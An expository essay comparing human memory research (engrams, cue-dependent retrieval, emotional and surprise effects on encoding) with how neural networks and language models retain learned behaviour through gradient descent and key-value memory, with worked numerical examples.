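# Human memory as an analogy for how learned behaviour persists in AI systems

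## How people store and retrieve memories, and how a neural network learns

People who build and study artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, often use terms from the psychology of memory. They say that a model has memorised a passage, that a habit survives underneath later training, or that a phrase triggers an old behaviour. In people and other animals, experience leaves a lasting change, which can lie unused for years until a suitable reminder brings it out. Using the same terms for a network implies that something similar happens there, which has to be tested by measurement. To understand those measurements, readers need to know what psychologists mean by storing and retrieving a memory, and what physically changes when a network learns.

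### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Psychologists divide memory into encoding, when a person learns from an experience and is changed by it; storage, when that change persists; and retrieval, when the person later uses it to recall, recognise or act. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023), a review of the cell biology, adds a stage of consolidation after encoding. A new memory is fragile and lasts only if the brain makes new proteins and strengthens the connections between the cells that were active during learning.

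Early memory researchers paid little attention to retrieval. Schacter, Eich and Tulving (1978), in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, examined the major reviews of memory research from 1885 to 1935 and found hardly any theory of retrieval. Psychologists of the period studied how deep an impression went and how fast it faded, and mostly assumed that association would bring it back. Richard Semon, a zoologist and private scholar in Munich who published *Die Mneme* in 1904, was one of the few exceptions. He thought the everyday word "memory" was too closely tied to conscious images, so he coined new terms.

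One of them, engram, has lasted. Semon (1921, English translation) defines it in *The Mneme* as the "enduring though primarily latent modification in the irritable substance" that a stimulus produces. Irritable substance is living tissue that can respond to stimulation, above all nerve tissue. "Enduring" distinguishes the engram from the after-effect of a stimulus, which fades within seconds or minutes. More importantly, the engram is latent, so an animal that has learned something and returned to rest looks just as it did before, and only its capacity to react has changed. Psychologists now often call the engram a memory trace, or simply a trace.

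Semon's example is a young dog that boys pelt with stones. Before the attack, the dog had no particular reaction to a boy bending down. Afterwards, generally for the rest of its life, the sight alone makes it run away howling. For Semon, the evidence of an engram is that the sight now produces a reaction it could not produce before, which an observer can show only by comparing the dog's behaviour before and after the attack. A howl when a stone lands is not evidence, because stones hurt any dog. A neural network requires the same comparison. If a prompt draws out a behaviour even from a model that never had the training in question, the behaviour is not evidence of what the training left behind.

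Semon used the word ecphory for bringing an engram out of its latent state. Psychologists now call this retrieval, and they call the input that triggers it a cue. A cue need only be part of the original situation. Semon once smelled hot olive oil while looking across at Capri from Naples, and afterwards a similar smell always brought back the view. He declined to guess what form an engram takes in the brain, which is probably one reason his definition still holds up. He also believed that offspring inherit engrams, which Schacter and colleagues count as a key scientific error.

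*The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations* (Rugg and Renoult, 2025) distinguishes active from latent representations. An active representation is a pattern of brain activity that currently supports a memory and can affect what the person thinks or does. A latent representation is a dormant change in the brain from which some of that information can later be retrieved. A woman busy parking her car has no active representation of her wedding, but she still has a latent one. On the usual account, a cue triggers part of the activity that the event first caused, and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps restore the rest. Retrieval only partly reproduces the original. Retrieved details mix with general knowledge and current expectations, and in rodents only a minority of the neurons active during learning become active again at retrieval.

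Rugg and Renoult also take a side in a philosophical dispute about what counts as a memory. They hold that a recollection is a memory only if the person would not have it without the past event. This requirement transfers well to networks, because an experimenter can sometimes train a second model without a particular example to settle whether the first model's behaviour depended on it.

Researchers usually infer the memory trace in an animal. Larner (2025), in *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias*, adopts the psychologist Morris Moscovitch's definition, in which an engram is necessary for a memory but is not a memory until a cue interacts with it. Larner uses "latent" more narrowly than Rugg and Renoult do, for engrams that natural cues do not readily activate, and adds "silent" engrams, which no natural cue activates but which a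 laboratory intervention may reactivate. The broader sense of "latent" is more useful for comparing brains with networks. In that sense, a latent trace is any trace that remains while the behaviour or recall it supports is not showing.

### Available and accessible information

A person may fail to recall something because the information is gone, or because it is still stored but the present cue doesn't retrieve it. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished these cases by calling information "available" if it is stored in memory at all, and "accessible" if the present cue can retrieve it.

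Their experiment used 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, once, from a tape recorder. The words came under category names, with one, two or four words per category. For instance, students might hear "weapons" and then "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember the words and could ignore the category names, but nobody told them how they would be tested. Half of each class then got answer sheets with blank numbered lines, and the other half got sheets that listed the category names.

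Both halves had received identical treatment until the students opened those sheets, so on average their memories must have held the same information. Any difference in recall therefore had to come from retrieval. Students with the category names recalled more words from all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them. It was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words, 19.8 more than students without them, a gain of 126%. On a second test, everyone had the category names. Students who had started with blank lines now recalled words they had missed shortly before, on every list except one of the short ones, though they never quite caught up with the other students.

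The category names seem to have worked by giving students access to whole categories. On lists with several words per category, students who recalled any word from a category recalled 2.32 of its words on average, whether or not the category's name was on the sheet.

Lucky guesses, such as writing "bomb" after reading "weapons", explain little of the advantage that cues gave. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest significant difference, where students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without. Based on published norms of what people say in response to a category name, guessing would account for about 0.16 correct words among those extra answers. The students with cues actually wrote down 1.7 more correct words.

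If a person recalls a word when given a better cue, the word was available in memory all along, but a word that no cue brings back may be lost or may need a cue that nobody has tried. Tulving and Pearlstone said that their results did not rule out real loss. Guessing is, if anything, a worse problem with networks, because a prompt can contain so much of the answer that the model could complete it without any stored information about the subject.

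### What changes when a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. The values it computes along the way, called activations, differ with every input and normally disappear when the computation ends. Training changes the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use.

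Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work through one step of training on a small model. The model estimates the probability that a review is positive from the number of positive words (3 in this review) and the number of negative words (2). It multiplies each count by an adjustable weight, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The two weights and the bias start at zero, so the model's first estimate is 0.5. The review is positive, so the correct output is 1.

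Training needs a measure of how wrong the estimate was, which is the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A correct answer with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Here it is 0.69. The next ingredient is the gradient, which gives for each weight the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. For this model the slope has a simple form:

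slope = (estimate − correct answer) × input

The two weights have slopes of −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 and −0.5 × 2 = −1.0, and the bias, whose input is always 1, has a slope of −0.5. Gradient descent moves each number a small distance against its slope. The distance depends on the learning rate, which the developer sets, here to 0.1. After one step the weights are 0.15 and 0.1 and the bias is 0.05. When the model processes the same review again, its estimate is 0.67 and the loss is 0.40.

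Those three changes are all the model retains from the review, and they are its nearest equivalent to an engram. Their size depends on the error. If the model had already given the review a 0.9 probability of being positive, the first weight would have moved by 0.03 instead of 0.15. The changes are also crude, since the weight for negative words went up just because this positive review happened to contain two of them, and it takes other reviews to correct that. Semon believed that each well-spaced repetition of a stimulus leaves a separate engram, but here every later review adjusts the same three numbers. Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples, which blends the contributions further.

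Suppose the next review has the same word counts but is negative. One more training step takes all three numbers slightly below zero, and the model now leans towards "negative", with an estimate of 0.44. A model trained only on the negative review would give 0.33, so the first review still affects the estimate, though an observer who recorded only the label would miss this. This example has only three numbers, so it proves nothing about a network with billions of weights, but it does show that a behaviour can reverse while some effect of the earlier training remains.

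Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by the same procedure at a much larger scale. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, throughout a very large collection of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as polite answers or refusals to help with a crime. Gradient descent again adjusts the weights, starting from their pretrained values, to lower the loss on the new examples. The procedure has no separate step for deleting or protecting what the model learned earlier.

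Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe pretraining as imprinting structures in the weights and fine-tuning as changing how readily the model uses them. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, fine-tuning would then mostly change accessibility. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs evidence in each case.

### Where information persists in an AI system

A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has retained that name, but may not have stored it in its weights. Information can persist in three places in such a system.

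| Place | How long it lasts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone trains or edits the model again | Pretraining, fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights |
| Text in the current context (instructions, conversation so far, attached documents) | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | Whatever the user, the model or a connected tool adds |
| External store (files, databases, saved notes) | Until someone revises or deletes the record | Ordinary writing and deleting |

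Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, make the same distinctions when comparing brains with language models, and point out that ordinary use does not normally change the weights. So if a user mentions a dog's name on Monday and the chatbot brings it up on Friday, the software probably saved a note and copied it into Friday's context. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers disagree on whether a document fetched in this way counts as external or contextual memory. The simplest description is that the context holds a copy of an original that remains in the store.

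Access can fail in the context too. Zhang and colleagues cite repeated findings that models make poor use of information in the middle of a very long text, even though all of it is available. But anyone can read what a context or a database contains, whereas a developer can print out every weight in a model and still not know whether the weights hold a given fact or habit. The main question here therefore concerns weights, where claims about hidden traces need testing.

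The question is whether what training leaves in a network's weights resembles human memory in how it forms, lasts and is retrieved. Most people who have been in a car crash remember that drive but have forgotten the uneventful one the day before. This can be called salience-weighted encoding, and the similar claim about networks is that surprising or important training examples leave a stronger mark than ordinary ones. A man who can no longer form a sentence in his school French may relearn it much faster than a beginner would, which suggests that a latent trace remains. A network might likewise retain something of a behaviour it has stopped showing. A woman who cannot name her childhood neighbours may remember their names when she walks down the old street. This is cue-based activation, and the equivalent in a network would be a prompt that brings out a behaviour because it resembles the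 situation in which the network learned it. Any one of these claims could be true of a given network while the other two are false.

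## How to state the analogy so that it can be tested

Almost any two things are alike in some respect, so saying that a network and a person both "remember" tells us little. Philosophers of science have studied what makes a comparison informative as well as fitting, and their work helps turn the three claims about networks into claims that could be proved wrong.

### When an analogy is useful

An argument from analogy starts with two systems that share some known features. One of them has a further feature, and the argument concludes that the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the system with the further feature the source and the other the target. Here, human memory is the source and a trained network is the target.

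In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using terms that partly go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that both systems are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that nobody has yet checked for in the target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of a scale-model aeroplane. Its ratio of wing length to tail length matches the real aircraft's, which is a positive analogy, while its being made of wood is a negative one. Engineers put the model in a wind tunnel to learn about the neutral part. A neutral analogy can turn out not to hold. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

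The positive analogy is that learning, in both people and networks, makes a lasting change that stays hidden until some input brings it out. The negative analogy is that ordinary use doesn't change a network's weights, and each change made in training combines many examples. The claims about stronger encoding of striking examples, latent traces and cues belong to the neutral analogy. The positive analogy is a reason to investigate them, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

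An analogy can fit perfectly and still be useless. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to think congruent line segments do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather. Benjamin Franklin's 1749 analogy between lightning and laboratory electricity was more useful. He listed twelve properties they shared, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the cracking sound. Laboratory electricity was also drawn to pointed metal. Franklin didn't know whether lightning was, so he called for an experiment to find out.

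Hesse required a causal connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. Franklin had only a correlation, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges her condition too strict. A looser version keeps most of its value. Whoever proposes the analogy should say what that feature depends on in the source, and nothing known about the target should rule that out. For example, if people relearn a forgotten language quickly because part of what they stored is still there, then the same prediction for a network depends on whether training left something usable in the weights, not on whether the network has anything like neurons.

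Analogies can also mislead a whole field. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks, and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum mechanics later gave a different explanation of those frequencies. Researchers who take the memory vocabulary for granted may similarly look only for effects that already have a name in psychology.

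### Comparing functions and experiments

Salehjahromi and colleagues propose comparing functions and experiments, not anatomy. Helping with retrieval does not make part of a model an artificial hippocampus. They ask the same four questions of both systems: where it represents information, how it recovers more of that information from a partial cue, how it writes or updates new information, and what happens when an experimenter interferes.

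The systems differ most in practice on the last of these. In mice, researchers can tag the neurons that were active during learning and later switch them on or off. In people and macaques, they are mostly limited to recording activity or disturbing a broad region. In a language model, they can alter chosen weights or activations, rerun the identical test and look for side effects. Salehjahromi and colleagues mainly want to use this access to generate ideas about brains, and they warn that a result from a language model can suggest hypotheses about the brain but is not evidence about it. The same warning applies in the other direction. That people remember a car crash better than a dull drive is only a reason to measure whether networks do something similar.

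They also suggest judging a changed memory by the same criteria in both systems. Suppose an animal has learned that a place is dangerous, and an experimenter then teaches it that the place is safe. The experimenter should ask whether the new learning extends to similar places, leaves unrelated fears unchanged, lasts, and fails under stress or in a new setting. Each question has a counterpart for a model whose behaviour a developer has changed. Testing only whether the old behaviour has stopped would leave nearly all of these questions unanswered.

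A comparison of functions can be too easy, though, because a loosely described function fits almost anything. For example, a library catalogue also recovers a whole record from a partial cue. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, guards against this with a table that lists a "risk of over-analogy" for each psychological concept. It cautions that the "episodes" a chatbot fetches from its saved notes are engineered records, not human recollections.

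### Four checks

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to answer in rhyme and then trains it to answer in prose. A user later finds that questions about nurseries bring the rhymes back. On the memory analogy, the model kept a latent trace of the rhyming, and the questions about nurseries are a cue. Four checks show whether that description is justified.

The measure should be the same for people and models. Tulving and Pearlstone counted the words that students recalled with and without category names. The counterpart for a model is the share of its answers that rhyme, over many questions, with and without the nursery wording. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach by giving language models tasks that psychologists designed for people. One task tests for the fan effect, in which the more facts a person learns about something, the harder each one is to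 retrieve. Similar results don't prove that the causes are the same, but without a common measure nobody can say what would count against the claim.

Next, the developer needs a matched control, like the comparison of Semon's dog before and after the attack. The control is a second copy of the model that started from the same weights and had the same prose training, but no training in rhyme. This copy will probably answer some nursery questions in rhyme too, so only the first model's additional rhymes can be due to its earlier training. Making such a copy is expensive for the largest models.

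The third check is to consider a rival explanation that needs no memory vocabulary. Perhaps the prose training consisted entirely of business questions, and gradient descent changed little about how the model answers anything else. If so, rhymes will return on every topic missing from the prose training, including spaceships. If the nursery acts as a cue, they should return mainly on topics from the rhyme training. The developer can test which explanation fits better by asking the model about spaceships.

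A broader rival explanation for many similarities between people and language models is that systems fitted to similar tasks may develop similar strengths and failings, even if they work quite differently inside. Some psychologists hold that human memory is fitted to supply whatever information a person is likely to need next. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* notes that a language model learns a formally similar task, predicting the next fragment of text.

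Finally, the claim should yield a new prediction, because memory terms can describe any result after the fact. If the rhymes come back, we can say they were latent, and if they don't, we can say that training erased them or that the user hasn't found the cue. The description becomes informative only when someone uses it to predict which of twenty new questions will bring the rhymes back, and those predictions are more accurate than the rival explanation's.

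### A memory built from overlapping patterns

One form of the analogy is precise enough to calculate with. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen described a "correlation matrix memory", a simple associative memory that stores pairs of patterns and returns the second pattern of a pair when given something like the first. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) uses it to connect psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. The paper calls the first pattern of each pair a key and the second a value. It compares the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a page, and the values to the text on that page.

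Each pattern is a list of numbers. To store a pair, the memory multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value, and adds the resulting grid of products to a single grid, M, that holds everything stored so far. With an encoding strength c for each pair, this gives:

M = c1 × (k1 times v1) + c2 × (k2 times v2) + …

To answer a cue, the memory multiplies the cue by M. The result works out as:

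answer = c1 × (overlap of cue with k1) × v1 + c2 × (overlap of cue with k2) × v2 + …

The overlap is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The answer is therefore a blend of all the stored values, and a value counts for more if its pair was stored strongly or its key resembles the cue.

Suppose a memory stores two pairs with strengths c1 and c2. The first pair has the key k1 = (1, 0) and the value +1, and the second has the key k2 = (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. Each key overlaps with itself by 1, and the two overlap with each other by 0.6, so the cue k1 returns c1 − 0.6 × c2. The cue (0.8, −0.6) returns 0.8 × c1 whatever the strength of the second pair, because its overlap with k2 is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

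| Cue | Both strengths 1 | c1 = 1, c2 = 2 | Control: first pair never stored, c2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = (1, 0) | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| k2 = (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

This table shows all three borrowed concepts. Doubling the strength of the second pair turns the answer to k1 from positive to negative, so which association prevails depends on strength. The first pair still contributes as much as before, which makes it a latent trace. Whether an observer can see that trace depends on the cue, since (0.8, −0.6) returns 0.8 both before and after the doubling.

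The control column shows that a trace of the first association remains even at k1, where it seems to have been overridden. The memory returns −0.2 there and the control returns −1.2, and the difference of 1 is the full strength of the first pair. An observer without the control to compare with would miss the trace.

The example also shows a limit on what "strength" can mean. Storing a pair five times at strength 1 has the same effect as storing it once at strength 5, so you can't tell from the finished memory alone whether it came from a single striking event or a dull one that happened repeatedly.

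### The same form in networks and in models of the brain

Nearly every neural network contains many linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) showed that gradient descent turns any such layer into a key-value memory. The final weights equal the starting weights plus the product of a key and a value for each training input. The key is the input, and the value is the error signal, which gives how far and in which direction the layer's output should have moved. They note that the mathematics dates from the 1960s.

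In the review classifier from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, for example, the key for the first review is (3, 2, 1), made up of the counts of positive and negative words and the constant input for the bias. The error signal is 0.05, which is the error (0.5) times the learning rate (0.1). Multiplying the key by the error signal gives (0.15, 0.1, 0.05), exactly the weights after that step. A new review with one positive word and no negative ones gives the cue (1, 0, 1). The dot product of this cue and the stored key is 4, and 4 × 0.05 adds 0.2 to the total, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.55. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a paper on image recognition, describes a gradient step in the same way, with the input as the address and the negative gradient as the signal to write there.

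So the layer stores a correction. Unlike a plain stored value, its size depends on what the memory already returns. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) calls this the delta rule and treats it as an improved way of writing to an associative memory.

The weights start at zero, and each training step is just large enough to correct the current error fully. After the first pair, the weights are (1, 0). The cue k2 now returns 0.6 instead of −1, so the next step corrects an error of −1.6 and changes the weights to (0.04, −1.28). The second association is now correct, but k1 returns 0.04, almost the same as in a memory that has learned nothing. The cue (0.8, −0.6) still returns 0.8. If training had alternated between the two pairs, the errors would have shrunk until the weights reached (1, −2), where both k1 and k2 return the correct values. The memory therefore had room for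 both associations, and k1 stopped retrieving the first one because of the order of training.

Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is "forgotten" in the key-value description, and Gershman and colleagues write that linear layers never forget, although access may be lost. This does not guarantee that a learned pair can be recovered from the weights. If a memory with weights (0.04, −1.28) is trained for one more step to return 0 for the cue (0.8, −0.6), its weights become (−0.6, −0.8), exactly those of a memory that learned only the second pair. No cue or measurement of the weights could then reveal that the first pair had been learned. A list of every training step would still include that pair, but the network keeps only the sum of the changes. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the information is no longer available.

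Irie and colleagues acknowledge that the same weights can be split into products in more than one way. Storing many keys in few dimensions makes this problem worse. One of their networks was trained on 384,000 inputs, counting repeats, and its layers each took in at most 800 numbers. With that many keys, a cue generally can't overlap with just one of them, the way (0.8, −0.6) did in the example.

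Overlap still gives a fair account of what that network does. Irie and colleagues trained it to classify handwritten digits and recorded every input to each layer during training. For each new image, they added up its overlap with the recorded inputs for each digit. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer for 85% of the images it classified correctly. For the images it got wrong, the largest total matched the network's wrong answer 60% of the time and the true digit only 21% of the time. These results are less impressive than they look, because the later layers of a classifier tend to group images by the answer the network will give, and any measure of similarity would pick that up. The method also requires a recording of the whole training run, so it can't be used on a model trained without one.

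Attention, the mechanism by which current language models draw on earlier parts of a text, has a similar form. The model computes a key and a value for each earlier word or word fragment, and a query for the current one. It measures the overlap of the query with every key and uses a function called softmax to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. As the differences between overlaps grow, softmax gives more of the weight to the best match. With the two keys above and k1 as the query, overlaps of 1 and 0.6 give weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, and an answer of 0.2. If the overlaps are ten times as large, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the answer is 0.96. These keys and values come from the current context and disappear with it, whereas the products in a linear layer come from training.

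Researchers now apply this description to the facts that language models learn. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports studies in which language models with the standard design store associations as products of this kind in their weight matrices. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites related analyses of a single such memory, in which word frequency and correlations between the words' internal codes affect learning speed and interference between associations.

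*A computational framework for memory engrams* (Gastaldi and Gerstner, 2024) models a network of biological neurons whose connections are also a sum of products. Each stored pattern specifies which neurons belong to an engram, and the model multiplies the pattern by itself instead of by a separate value. Neurons in the same engram therefore excite one another, so a cue that activates some of them tends to activate the rest.

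Overlap matters here too, because if two concepts shared too many neurons, a person could no longer recall one without the other. From recordings in patients with epilepsy, researchers estimate that about 0.23% of the neurons in the relevant region respond to a given person or place. Out of 200,000 neurons that would be 460, and two unrelated engrams should have only one or two in common by chance. Concepts that a person associates with each other share 4–5% of their neurons, against less than 1% for unrelated ones. The model's activity keeps changing until it settles on one stored pattern, whereas Kohonen's linear memory returns a blend. Gastaldi and Gerstner stress that the link between engrams and such groups of neurons is a hypothesis.

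### How much a shared form supports

Hesse called two systems formally analogous if the same mathematical laws govern both, and materially analogous if they are alike in ways that people can observe without any theory. A wire and a pipe are formally analogous because voltage along a wire equals current times resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals flow times a constant. An engineer can therefore work out one from measurements of the other, but can't infer that a cut wire will leak as a cut pipe does, because the equation doesn't describe leaking.

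The likeness between associative memories and networks is formal in this sense, and it supports predictions that follow from overlap between inputs. New learning should interfere most with old learning when their inputs are similar, and an old behaviour should return most readily for inputs that resemble the old training and differ from the new. The likeness doesn't support predictions that depend on other facts about people, such as the effects of sleep or emotion. It also doesn't show that networks share a human architecture, because the same algebra describes the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s.

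The philosopher John Norton argues that a good analogy depends on a particular fact that holds in both systems. Galileo could infer that the moon has mountains from points of light beyond the edge of its sunlit part, because shadows form on the moon in the same way as on earth. For memory and networks, the candidate fact is that both add up overlapping patterns. This has been proved for a single linear layer, but for brains it is a conjecture with some support. Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw between memory and networks speculative.

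Even for networks, the theorem covers one layer at a time. In a deep network, each layer's inputs come from earlier layers, which training also changes. A prompt from early in training may produce quite different activations a month later, so that they no longer overlap with the key stored the first time. The two-key memory has fixed keys, so it can't model this kind of forgetting.

The algebra also provides a rival explanation of the kind the third check requires, one that doesn't refer to memory. A layer's output is its original output plus past corrections, each weighted by how similar its input was to the current one. If this accounts for everything a network does when an old behaviour returns, "latent trace" and "cue" are convenient names for terms in a sum. To show that the comparison with people adds something, researchers would have to find an effect that occurs in both human memory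 and the network but that the sum does not predict.

Gershman and colleagues make one such prediction, though it concerns brains. As people learn two routes that share a stretch, the hippocampus responds to that stretch less and less similarly on the two routes. If only the keys have moved apart and the stored content is intact, such changes in long-term memory should be reversible. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. A developer could make a similar prediction about a network by measuring how much the activations for each new prompt overlap with those from the old training and with those from the new, then ranking the prompts by how strongly they should bring back the old behaviour.

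## Whether networks retain surprising examples more strongly

The designer of the two-key memory chose how strongly to store each pair. In people, the strength of a memory depends partly on how they react to the event, and researchers have traced much of the mechanism. A network has no such reactions, but training changes its weights more for some examples than for others.

### Why people remember arousing events

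People recall arousing pictures better than dull ones and recognise them with more confidence. This advantage doesn't depend only on what the picture shows. The review *A vagal route to memory* (Szeska, Ventura-Bort and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a picture of a tool or an animal becomes more memorable when it is paired with an electric shock or a cash reward.

In the usual explanation, an arousing event makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline. Adrenaline can't pass from the blood into the brain, but it stimulates the vagus nerve, which carries the signal to the brainstem. There, a small structure called the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline across much of the brain, including to the amygdala, which influences how strongly other regions, such as the hippocampus, store the event. Beta-blockers, which dampen the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, prevent the memory advantage,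 and so does damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

The memory advantage for emotionally arousing material also grows with time. *Disentangling emotional source memory* (Ventura-Bort, Katsumi and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the advantage was smaller three to five minutes after learning than a day or more later. This suggests that arousal acts largely on consolidation, which happens after the event.

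An experiment on male mice supports this. In *Posttraining noradrenergic stimulation maintains hippocampal engram reactivation* (Gulmez Karaca, Bahtiyar and colleagues, 2025), each mouse explored two identical objects in one arena and then two of another kind in a second arena. For the test, one of the arenas held one object of each kind. A mouse that remembers which object belongs where spends longer on the misplaced one. Untreated mice still favoured the misplaced object after 10 days but not after 14, although they still recognised the objects. Mice given a low dose of yohimbine, a drug that raises noradrenaline, straight after training still favoured it at 14 days.

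The drug had not improved their memory at three days, and may have impaired it, so it seems to have slowed forgetting without making the memory stronger at the start. But after a shorter training session, the same dose did improve memory at three days. A dose about three times as high had no clear benefit in either case.

Yonelinas and Ritchey (2015) explain the growing advantage of emotional memories without extra consolidation. They propose that the amygdala links an item to the emotion it caused, and that people forget this link more slowly than the link between the item and its surroundings. On either account, the gap between emotional and neutral memories widens over time.

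Surprise also improves memory, through a partly separate mechanism. In *Multiple routes to enhanced memory for emotionally relevant events*, Rouhani, Niv and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who expects a $1,000 tax refund but instead owes $1,000. The outcome is −$1,000, but the prediction error, the difference between outcome and expectation, is −$2,000. In one experiment they review, people predicted whether each picture in a series would lead to a shock. They later recognised pictures better when the result had surprised them, whether or not they got a shock, and arousal did not account for the effect. In another experiment, advance information made a stressful event less surprising. This largely removed the usual memory advantage, although people's physical stress response was just as strong.

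The effect of surprise appears in tests straight after learning as well as 24 hours later, so unlike the effect of arousal, it doesn't seem to need time to develop. That makes it the more promising of the two effects to look for in a network, which has prediction errors but no stress hormones.

### Emotion as a stronger link to context

People's better recall of emotional items depends on what else they studied, which we wouldn't expect if they simply stored those items more strongly. In one experiment, people who studied a mixed list of pictures recalled 58% of the emotional ones and 47% of the neutral ones. When each kind had its own list, the figures were 57% and 56%. Nearly all of the difference in the mixed list came from worse recall of the neutral pictures.

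Talmi, Lohnas and Daw (2019), in *A Retrieved Context Model of the Emotional Modulation of Memory*, explain this with the emotional context maintenance and retrieval model. In this model, "context" is a person's slowly changing mental state, treated as a blend of recent items in which the latest count most. Memory links each item to the context in which it was studied. At the test, the current context cues recall, and the studied items compete to be recalled. Each recalled item brings back part of its own context, which helps to cue the next.

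Emotion enters the model in two ways. Emotional items share an emotional context, so recalling one makes the others easier to recall. They also attract more attention during study, which the model represents as a stronger link between item and context. The model failed to reproduce the results for mixed and separate lists with the shared context alone, but succeeded once the stronger links were added. In a mixed list, an emotional item tends to be recalled first and then cues other emotional items, so neutral items are recalled less often. In a list of only emotional items, every item has the same extra strength, so none has an advantage.

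The model also explains why the advantage grows with delay. It assumes that people later have trouble returning to the mental state of a particular moment but can still return to an emotional state. The evidence for this is incomplete. The review *The power of negative and positive episodic memories* (2022) notes that people tend to recall negative items in clusters, but that no one had shown that people who cluster more also have a larger memory advantage. *Can neural correlates of encoding explain the context dependence of reward-enhanced memory?* (2023) found that the benefit of rewarding people for remembering certain items also depends on what else is in the list. The model predicts this, but it could also happen because people concentrate on the items that carry a larger reward.

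Emotion doesn't improve memory for everything about an event. Ventura-Bort and colleagues pooled seven studies with 333 young adults, who saw everyday objects laid over pleasant, neutral or unpleasant scenes. A week later, they saw the objects again and said which kind of scene had been behind each. Overall, they were more accurate for neutral scenes. But when they reported remembering details of the original moment, they were more accurate for pleasant and unpleasant ones. The type of scene made little difference to how well they remembered the objects.

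Attention may explain part of this mixture. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* (2025) reports studies in which emotion impaired memory for the surroundings because it captured people's attention. Once the researchers used eye-tracking data to correct for this, emotion improved memory for the surroundings. Emotion can also impair memory for what comes next. In *Valence Effects on Episodic Memory in Young and Old Adults* (2025), Constantinou, Yankouskaya and Burianová showed 46 people an image and then a seven-second video of an everyday activity. People remembered the video less well if the image was negative.

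In humans, the memory advantage of striking experiences depends on what competes at recall, how much time has passed and which details the test covers. A claim that a network stores something more strongly should specify the same conditions.

### How hard one example pushes on the weights

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, known as cross-entropy, the slope for the correct token's score is the estimate minus the correct answer, as in the review classifier. Zhang and Emami (2026) write it out in *Memory Dial*:

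slope = p − 1

When the model gives the correct token a probability of p, gradient descent pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.99 for a token predicted at 0.01 and 0.10, about a tenth as much, for one predicted at 0.90. This looks like salience-weighted encoding that results directly from how the training update is calculated.

The push soon stops growing, though, because it can never exceed 1. The table compares it with the loss and with the rise in the token's score needed to reach a probability of 0.90 if all the other scores stayed fixed.

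| Probability before training | Push on the score | Loss | Rise in score needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 11.4 |

In a single training step, the score of a token the model gave a one-in-ten-thousand chance rises only slightly more than that of a token it gave a one-in-a-hundred chance. But the less likely token starts from a lower probability, so if training continues until the model has learned both, its score will have changed more in total.

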